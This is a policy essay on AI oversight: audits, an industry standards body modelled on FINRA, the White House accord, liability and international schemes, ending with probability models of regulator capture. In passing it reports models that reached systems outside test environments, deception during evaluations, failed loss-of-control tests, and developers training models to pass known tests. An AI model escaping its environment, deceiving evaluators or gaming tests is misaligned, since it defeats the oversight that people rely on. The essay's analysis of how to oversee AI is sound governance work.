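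A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake. Developers could gain from this high threshold, because the government could not intervene over a serious but smaller danger.

Supporters of the focus on catastrophe can reply that society can learn from ordinary mistakes but may not recover from an extreme one. Courts and existing regulators can also deal with many everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring, but few can test whether a model would escape its operators' control. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so it makes sense to use them where nobody else can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues' own paper offers some support for this view, citing a survey whose respondents found IVOs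 useful mainly when harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or when existing oversight was inadequate.

The reply justifies giving catastrophic risks priority in compulsory audits of frontier developers. It doesn't justify waiting to act until a catastrophe is imminent, when it may be too late to prevent it. Auditors could still examine other risks. Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers both weapons and self-harm, and Kalkar and colleagues would decide case by case whether a particular use was risky enough to need an IVO.

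### The test case

Suppose the developer whose model failed a loss-of-control test is American, and the federal government wants to use the model. In California, the developer could choose not to hire an IVO.

The Illinois law would give outsiders more information, but perhaps not in time. Developers do not have to report a model's deception as an incident if it occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. A developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it supplies the model to a customer, but it can remove details to protect national security. If it uses the model only internally, it must periodically send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments. The annual audit could be many months away.

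The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. It would have to report a violation if the framework ruled out using a model that failed this test, but there might be no violation to report if the framework let executives make exceptions. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so the developer could argue that the framework didn't cover the government's use of the model. In any case, the auditor could not stop the model, and the attorney general could seek only a small fine for a first violation.

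Under Kalkar and colleagues' full scheme, the developer could not pick a friendlier IVO or suppress the result, and the public statement would report the failure. If the developer disputed the result, a panel with no role in the original test would re-examine it. The finding would be much more credible than the developer's own report. Insurers might refuse to cover the model, and people it later harmed could use the finding in court. But a regulator would still have to decide whether to block the model, and the government that wants the model might control that regulator.

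Under the federal proposals, the same government would also license the auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, whose head the president can dismiss at will. An IVO might fear losing its licence if it reported the failure, and so might every other IVO that could give a second opinion. This would be common-cause capture, even if several private firms had tested the model separately. Licensing by states or by an independent non-profit would reduce the danger, but the Great American AI Act could remove some of the state laws that provide a separate check.

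If the developer also sold the model in Europe, the European Commission could investigate without the American government's permission. It could restrict the model there, and the threat of losing European customers might persuade the developer to fix the problem first. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Commission could not stop the American government from running the model at home.

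## A standards body run by the industry

A federal licensing scheme for auditors needs a law, and Congress has not passed one. Developers could act sooner by setting up a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one in September 2026. The same month, six companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump that relies on each of them to police itself.

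### Why let developers regulate themselves?

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe skilled evaluators as the scarcest resource for an oversight body after access to the models. An industry body could borrow evaluators from developers and buy enough computing power for large tests.

An industry-run body could also change its rules quickly. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that such a body might update its tests every three months. Congress is much slower. In September, the Speaker of the House said that technological progress had made an earlier House plan for AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

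The best argument for self-regulation is that it could reduce unsafe racing before any law passes. If all the leading developers sign a contract to run the same tests, none of them falls behind the others by running them. Each also has a reason to report a competitor that cheats. Hassabis thinks the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

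Developers also want to know in advance what they have to do. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies considered the government's demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A published test applied to every developer would leave officials less room to favour or punish a particular company.

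### How American brokers regulate themselves

Most of the 2026 proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the US. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

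FINRA is powerful because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and a firm it expels generally has to leave the business.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules. FINRA's examiners visit the riskiest firms every year and the others at least once every four years. If they find a violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can negotiate a settlement or bring the case to a hearing panel, which usually includes two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. A firm that loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

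FINRA's fines can be much larger than those in Illinois's AI law. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

A body for frontier AI would have very few members, unlike FINRA. If five developers shared its costs equally, losing one would remove a fifth of its income. Every important case would also involve a company that helped fund the body and perhaps sat on its board. FINRA can expel a broker without risking its own future, but an AI body that expelled Google or OpenAI might not survive.

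### From Hassabis's plan to the Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models, whatever their country of origin. Smaller companies and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

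At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It could also check whether the model tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before developers could use them in the American market.

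Hassabis expects the body to write its first tests in consultation with developers. It would later create secret tests of its own, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. A developer that knows the questions can improve a model's score without making the model safer.

The plan won praise from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The president had not yet reviewed the proposal, and it was unclear how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run, or how much control the SEC would have.

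One reason to choose the SEC to supervise AI safety is that, according to Fortune (2026), it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority concerns the securities industry, so Congress would probably have to extend it before an AI body could have powers like FINRA's. Even then, a court might object to giving a private body so much public power.

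OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarised a report by The Information that the three companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The reports did not specify what enforcement powers the body would have.

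The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. They reportedly lost it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

### What changes without a federal overseer?

Unless the law makes membership compulsory, a developer can avoid a penalty by resigning. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model before the Standards Authority has finished testing it, and the fine for doing so is $500 million. If the developer must be a member to sell its models, breaking the rule costs it $100 million overall. If it can resign, it can give up its membership instead of paying the fine. Membership might bring customers' trust or cheaper insurance, but if those benefits are worth only $100 million, the developer gains $300 million overall by releasing the model early and resigning.

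Members could make resignation more expensive by depositing money that they would forfeit if they left. In this example, a deposit of more than $300 million would remove the gain from cheating. A private body can therefore have real penalties if its members agree to them beforehand. But a deposit can't bind a developer that never joins, and the companies most willing to cut safety work have the least reason to join.

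Federal supervision would also help with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over those commissions. A private AI body that organised a slowdown could not make the same argument.

That case also shows the danger of letting competitors write rules together. The fixed commissions protected brokers from price competition until the SEC abolished them in May 1975. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has accused the leading American AI developers of forming a similar "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with these companies, so it has a stake in the dispute. But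 without a body like the SEC to review the rules, it would be hard to tell which ones made AI safer and which mainly kept out competitors.

One advantage of losing the federal overseer is that the White House can't replace the head of a private body or order it to approve a model. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The government could still pressure the companies that fund the body, especially if it was also a major customer of theirs.

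### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside a test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord asks each company for four layers of protection but originally gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December.

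| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the abilities and alignment of models, and keep them from hacking other systems | Company managers | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Company managers | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
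| External auditor | Assesses whether the controls work | The company hires it | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receives reports from the internal teams and auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes the problems | The company's board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These are sensible precautions. An engineer who finds a problem could report it to someone besides the manager in charge of the product, and directors could no longer easily claim that nobody had told them. The deadlines are close enough that outsiders will soon know whether the companies have hired anyone. But the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit, and the commitment on board committees is weakly worded. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" the committees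 meet by the end of January.

All four layers are inside the company or work for it. A chief executive determined to release a model can pressure the managers, the internal team and the auditor, and may have helped choose the directors. This makes the accord vulnerable to common-cause capture, even though it has more layers than some schemes that rely on a public regulator.

American law requires something similar for company accounts, with protections that the accord lacks. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required publicly listed companies to have independent audit committees. It also created a separate board to inspect auditors, and introduced criminal penalties for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

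The accord has no penalties of its own. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could act against a developer that lied about having an auditor. But a developer that hired a weak auditor, or ignored a good one, might not have deceived anyone.

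The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord mentions that its measures might eventually become law. If the Standards Authority starts work, it could turn the accord's general promises into specific tests.

### Who counts as an auditor?

The accord asks for an independent external auditor but doesn't define who would qualify. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also has no rules on conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm to help design its safety controls and pay the same firm to assess them. The developer could also ask the auditor to examine only the controls it expected to work. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

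Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another auditing firm, also asks for rules, partly because they would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms could profit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, and established auditors might write the requirements to suit themselves.

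Their complaint is still correct. Human Resources Director, a trade publication rather than an auditing firm, also notes in *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) that the accord names no auditors. The firms' interest is a better reason to be careful about who writes the rules than to have no rules. The Standards Authority plans to certify auditors, but the developers would then be approving the people who audit them. It may also start too late to influence the companies' first choice of auditors, due by 31 December.

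### How to make an industry body more independent

Nguyen and colleagues think a body modelled on FINRA could work if its founders design it carefully. They worry less about whether it is public or private than about who pays for each part of its work.

The work would have three parts. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing tools, which would make different evaluators' results comparable. Research institutes and non-profits would then test the models. For example, the RAND Corporation, which has experience with classified research, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

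This goes further than FINRA, which relies on a board with more public members than industry members. Nguyen and colleagues worry that the public members of such a board can slowly acquire conflicts of interest. Separate funding would still protect the definition of safety if that happened. But a government that wants to use a model isn't a neutral source of funding either.

Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit to several years of funding and model access, so that a company couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. The agreement would cover models that developers use only internally. Hassabis's 30-day review could miss those models because it begins when a developer is preparing a release.

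An AI body would also have to handle secrets that FINRA never sees. A finding that a model can hack into power stations would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and the body would hold such findings about every leading developer's models. Nguyen and colleagues propose a public rating, a confidential report for the developer and a classified report on the most dangerous abilities. They want to agree on these categories before the first sensitive finding, because officials tend to classify more information when nobody has set limits. A small group with security clearances could tell the evaluators about new threats, but the government would not write the tests.

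Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to be modest about its early results, because the science of testing is immature and models change after a test. They propose that it certify a developer's ongoing safety process rather than a single model version, although a company with a good process can still produce a dangerous model. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since people in Brussels or Seoul are unlikely to trust an American industry body that excludes them.

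### What the history of finance suggests

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, published by the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organisations can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), supports this warning. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting many large companies' shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which benefited dealers at investors' expense. The NASD owned the market and was supposed to police the dealers. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to act on signs of misconduct and that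 dealers had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better supervision and to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry.

Outsiders discovered the problem because share prices were public, and a government agency then had the power to fix it. The results of AI safety tests are mostly secret, and the Standards Authority would have no such agency above it. If the Authority published its test results, outsiders might at least notice when it was too lenient.

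Government supervision doesn't always work, though. Between 2003 and 2005 the NASD received several credible warnings about the certificates Allen Stanford's company was selling, but some of its staff doubted that offshore certificates were within their authority. SEC examiners had suspected fraud since 1997, but the $7 billion scheme continued until 2009.

Supporters of self-regulation can accept much of this history. Hassabis wanted federal oversight from the start and expected the tests to become compulsory. His plan also tries to protect smaller companies by exempting them until they build a frontier model. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways but agrees that it leaves questions open. For these supporters, an imperfect industry body that starts work now is better than a public regulator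 that Congress may never create.

That is a good reason to begin with self-regulation, provided it doesn't make a law less likely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. If politicians come to share Sacks's view, a voluntary scheme could delay the stronger oversight that Hassabis originally proposed.

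### The test case

Suppose the developer whose model failed a loss-of-control test has signed the accord, and the US government wants to use the model.

The company's internal team would know about the failure, and the board committee should hear about it, but the external auditor might have little to criticise. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A test that catches a dangerous model is operating as intended, so the auditor could give the controls a good report even though the model was unsafe.

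The company is supposed to fix the problem, but its own directors would decide whether it had done enough. They might refuse to release the model for fear of lawsuits or a public scandal. If they agreed to let the government use it, nobody else could invoke the accord to stop them. The only signatory from outside the industry is the president, whose government wants the model.

The Standards Authority would make the failure harder to hide if it tested the model itself. Unlike the developer's auditor and directors, competitors would have a commercial reason to insist on a penalty. But they might be lenient because their own models could fail next, or because they wanted government contracts. If the rules covered only public releases, the developer could give the model to an intelligence agency without breaking them.

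Federal supervision would make it easier to stop the developer from selling the model to the public, but would do less to stop the government from using it. If the body worked like FINRA, the developer could appeal its decisions to the SEC, whose members the president appoints, and the SEC could rewrite the body's rules to exempt national security work.

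## The case against a powerful overseer

Federal supervision would let an industry body impose serious penalties, but it would also give the president's appointees control over the body's rules. Some critics think problems like this have no good solution and that a powerful overseer could do more harm than good. Several of them propose a different way to control AI.

### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

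Trump's adviser David Sacks argues that large developers benefit from strict rules because small ones can't afford to follow them. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments and audits. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

The argument depends on fixed costs. An audit costs a small company nearly as much as it costs a large one. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* that Anthropic was on course in August for $65 billion in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would take about 0.0015% of that, but 20% of the annual revenue of a start-up that brings in $5 million.

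Rules that apply to each model could be worse. Sacks points out that a big lab may sell a single family of models, while other companies build many small custom ones for businesses. Reviewing 40 custom models at $300,000 each would cost $12 million.

Some critics go further and say that developers exaggerate the dangers of AI to get such rules. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a law can protect large companies even if everyone who asked for it believed them.

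### What happened in other industries

The effects of the EU's data protection law support Sacks's argument. The law took effect in 2018 and applied to companies of almost any size. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites dropped smaller suppliers of web technology first, so the market became 17% more concentrated. The increase faded overall by the end of the year but lasted among advertising suppliers.

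Delay can also keep small companies out. Ariel Stern found that American regulators took about seven months longer to approve the first medical device of a new type than the next one, and that small firms were less likely to introduce the first. A start-up that spends $20 million a month would need another $140 million to survive such a wait. But approval was faster once regulators had published clear guidelines. This is a reason for an AI overseer to publish its requirements early.

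Studies of the whole American economy are less worrying. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found no sign that federal regulation explained the long decline in new businesses. Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang estimated that firms spend an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on following rules. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees rather than at the smallest ones, possibly because many rules exempt very small firms.

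The evidence is therefore strongest against rules that cover everyone, and much weaker against audits of a few frontier developers, because the cost of computing already keeps most competitors out.

### Where should the threshold be?

In August, Amodei responded to criticism that the investor Gavin Baker made on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. According to Kahn, Amodei said many of the rules Anthropic favours exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or cover only the most capable models.

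Sacks accepts part of this reply. In October, he wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The disagreement is partly about the bill's threshold, which would treat a model as frontier if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Sacks objects that leading models use about 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

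A rough calculation supports Sacks here. An Nvidia H100 chip working at about 40% of its top speed performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, those hours cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The threshold will also catch more companies as computing gets cheaper. The Illinois law reduces this problem by setting a higher threshold and a minimum revenue.

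Exemptions have their own problems. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American accounting rules, researchers found that some companies invested less and paid out more cash, apparently to stay small enough to avoid the full requirements. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards.

Legislators could raise the threshold as leading models grow. That would protect new companies, but it would also exempt models as capable as those regulators considered dangerous a few years earlier. The right choice depends on whether society has learned to defend itself against those models by then.

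### An agency that answers to the president

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that any federal AI agency would become an instrument of the White House. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency for AI, and Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release. The president could fire the head of either one.

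Such an official could approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's. The delay might look like caution, because outsiders would not see the test results. Even a fair decision would lose credibility if people expected the president to interfere.

However, the government can already use supply-chain rules and export controls against developers, as it did against Anthropic. An agency that had to follow published tests might leave officials less room for favouritism than these broad powers do. This would work only if someone could make the agency follow its own tests.

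Gadinis would instead copy international accounting. Accountants' organisations began writing international standards in 1973. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, the standards board separated from the industry that funded it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

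For AI, a similar board would write the standards, and independent auditors would check whether developers met them. No president could dismiss the board, but governments could still pressure it, as they did in accounting. During the 2008 financial crisis, the EU threatened to write its own exception to a rule that made banks report falling asset values. The accounting board relaxed the rule within days, without its usual consultation. Accounting standards matter mainly because governments make companies follow them, so Gadinis's plan would still need laws to bind an unwilling developer.

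### Can Congress give the job to a private body?

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, sees good reasons to give private experts authority over AI. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier argues that the government has too little expertise and moves too slowly, and that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than they trust the US government. But Frazier warns of constitutional barriers that supporters may underestimate. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (2026), Frazier wants new governance limited to clear market failures and cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development.

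One barrier is a 1936 Supreme Court decision that struck down a law letting large coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the whole industry. In 1940 the court upheld a revised law under which private boards could propose coal prices but a public agency set them. A private body can therefore help regulate an industry if a public agency stays in charge.

Courts still disagree about how much control a federal agency must have over a private regulator. In 2022 an appeals court struck down the powers of a private horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change its rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, but courts then split over whether the authority could enforce the rules. In 2024 another court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator with similar powers might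 have to wait for a federal agency to review its decision before it could ban a dangerous developer.

Fines raise a separate problem. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that people the SEC seeks to fine for fraud have a right to a jury trial. In June 2026 a court upheld FINRA's authority over a brokerage owner who had never registered with it, but the judges also raised doubts about cases decided without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026).

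Congress could still create a private AI regulator by placing it under a federal agency and having juries decide large fines. But since *Slaughter*, that agency would answer to the president, so fixing the constitutional problem would make the political one worse. Auditors who only report evidence are safer on both counts, because they don't exercise the government's power to punish.

### Who could stop a global overseer?

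A body that could stop any country from building dangerous AI would need enormous power. It might control the electronic locks on the best chips and know where every large data centre is. Anyone who took it over could shut down rivals' AI and keep their own running.

Advanced AI could also make power easier to keep. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do most of the work people do, and Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that it might automate policing, propaganda and military work. Rulers have always needed people for these jobs, and people can refuse. Secrecy would make abuse harder to prevent. Bostrom points out that only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman did not know about it as vice president.

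People disagree about centralising this power because they fear different failures. Suppose ten national overseers each have an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that all ten are captured is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten for a single global overseer with the same risk. Someone who mainly fears a world dictatorship should therefore prefer the ten. But the chance that at least one of them is captured is about 65%, so a single global overseer might be safer if one badly controlled model could endanger everyone.

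### Which designs are most exposed?

| Objection | Certifying states | Treaty inspectorate | Licensed auditors | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High costs for small companies | Depends on the standards that states must adopt | Low if it inspects only large data centres | High if every small model needs an audit | High if large developers write rules for everyone |
| Control by a president | High for the US regulator, lower for foreign examiners | Lower, though powerful members can apply pressure | High if a federal agency grants the licences | High under federal supervision, lower without it |
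| US limits on private power | Low, because states impose the penalties | Low, because governments run it | Low if auditors only report findings | High if the law makes developers join and obey |
| Global domination | Low, because it can't shut down a model | High if it controls chips directly | Low | Low unless it becomes the only route to the world market |

The argument about costs applies to every overseer that makes demands on developers, although a sensible threshold greatly weakens it. The constitutional argument applies only to private bodies that hold public power in the US. The fear of global domination is a reason to limit an international body's powers rather than to avoid having one.

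### Lawsuits and insurance

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants product liability and market pressure to discipline developers, and opposes an approval process that would replace liability. The EU is also strengthening liability. From 9 December 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under *strict liability*, so an injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

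Insurers that expected to pay for accidents could add pressure before anyone gets hurt, by charging reckless developers more or refusing to cover a model that had failed a safety test. Injured people, judges, juries and insurers would share power, and would be harder to capture together than one regulator. But developers could lobby legislators for immunity, and insurers competing for customers could lower their standards.

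Liability works best when the company can pay for the damage. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million, or 5% of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers might not be able to cover such a loss either.

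Lawsuits would also be a poor check if the government wanted a model that had failed a loss-of-control test. Since 1988, American military contractors have had a defence against some lawsuits if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Telling the government about the failed test might therefore help a developer use this defence.

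### Shares for investors around the world

Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares widely, including to investors in rival countries. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign governments could vote as shareholders and regulate the products sold in their own countries. Bostrom argues that rivals who shared in the profits would have less reason to race, and that the plan could start immediately because company law already exists.

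Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), to compare the shareholding plan with an American government project. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. A project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. The shareholding plan is slightly more equal, but most people would still have almost no influence.

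Votes could be even more concentrated than shares. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If investors held 900 million one-vote shares and the founders held one million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would own 0.1% of the company but have most of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

The plan also creates a route to capture. Bostrom wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will resist an attempt to seize the company. But a politician with a large investment might also oppose a safety rule that lowered the share price. The company and the government could each block a dangerous project, but neither would if both wanted to use the model.

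### One international project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill favours a joint project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire companies to develop the AI and would ban frontier training outside the project. Without close competitors, the project could pause for safety work.

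The US would have 52% of the votes and could win most decisions alone. But major decisions, including whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. At least five other founders would therefore have to agree before the US could use a model that had failed a safety test. This is a much stronger check on the home government than company ownership provides.

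But the voting rule may have a loophole. Companies and individuals could buy some of the 23% of shares reserved for later investors, but only countries could vote. If they bought all 23% and the project counted only countries' votes, the US share would rise to 67.5%, just over two-thirds, and the founders' agreement would be the only real check.

The US might also take over the project. MacAskill would give every founding government access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and would divide the encrypted model among the founders so that no country could run it alone. These protections would have to work against the US, which would host half the computers. Even if the protections worked, the founders could agree to use their monopoly against everyone else. Forethought presents the plan as tentative and lists concentration of power and bureaucracy among its main risks.

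### Mutual threats

States could also deter each other without a strong central body. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described what they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one country seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. An international body might only keep a list of large data centres and pass on warnings.

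If each powerful state made its own threats, nobody could capture the whole system by capturing a single body. But weaker states would have little say, and each government would rely on its own intelligence agencies. A developer might persuade its government to attack by exaggerating a foreign competitor's progress.

Mistakes could be disastrous. AI progress is gradual and hard to observe, so rivals might disagree about when a project had become dangerous. If the chance of a serious false alarm were 5% a year, the chance of at least one in a decade would be about 40%.

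The threat of sabotage might stop a government from using an unsafe model, even if that government could veto any action at the UN. But its rivals would have to learn about the failed test and find the computers running the model. They might also decide that a model used only for cyber defence wasn't worth the risk of war.

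## Whether more layers make capture harder

Extra layers of oversight add little protection if one actor can capture them all, and overseers often share staff, funders, sources of information and governments. The protection also depends on how many overseers must approve a model before its developer can use it.

### Three bodies and a voting rule

Suppose three bodies review a model, and a captor has an independent 20% chance of controlling each one. Suppose also that the bodies it doesn't control never make mistakes. The captor might want to get an unsafe model approved, as the developer and government do in the test case, or to block a safe one, as a competitor might.

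If all three bodies must approve, the captor gets an unsafe model through only by controlling all of them, which has a probability of 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.008. But any one captured body can block a safe model, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.488. If decisions need only two of the three bodies, each risk is 3 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> × 0.8 + 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.104.

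| Rule | Captor gets an unsafe model approved | Captor blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 20% | 20% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two of three decide | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Any one of three can approve | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| Three of five decide | 5.8% | 5.8% |

When a developer can pick its own auditor, or move to whichever country has the most lenient regulator, any one of these bodies can in effect approve a dangerous model. With five auditors to choose from, the chance that at least one is captured is 67%. Licensing more auditors then makes capture easier, unless someone other than the developer chooses which one does the work.

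Suppose there is also a 10% chance that one actor controls all three bodies, perhaps because the same minister appoints their heads. If all three must approve, the chance of an unsafe approval rises from 0.8% to 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008). Adding two more bodies under the same minister would reduce it only to 10.0%, whereas halving the minister's chance of controlling them all would reduce it to 5.8%. The shared risk also raises each body's chance of capture from 20% to 28%, but even if that stayed at 20%, the chance of an unsafe approval would be 10.1%.

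More layers can therefore help, but in this example the voting rule and shared dependence matter more than the number of layers.

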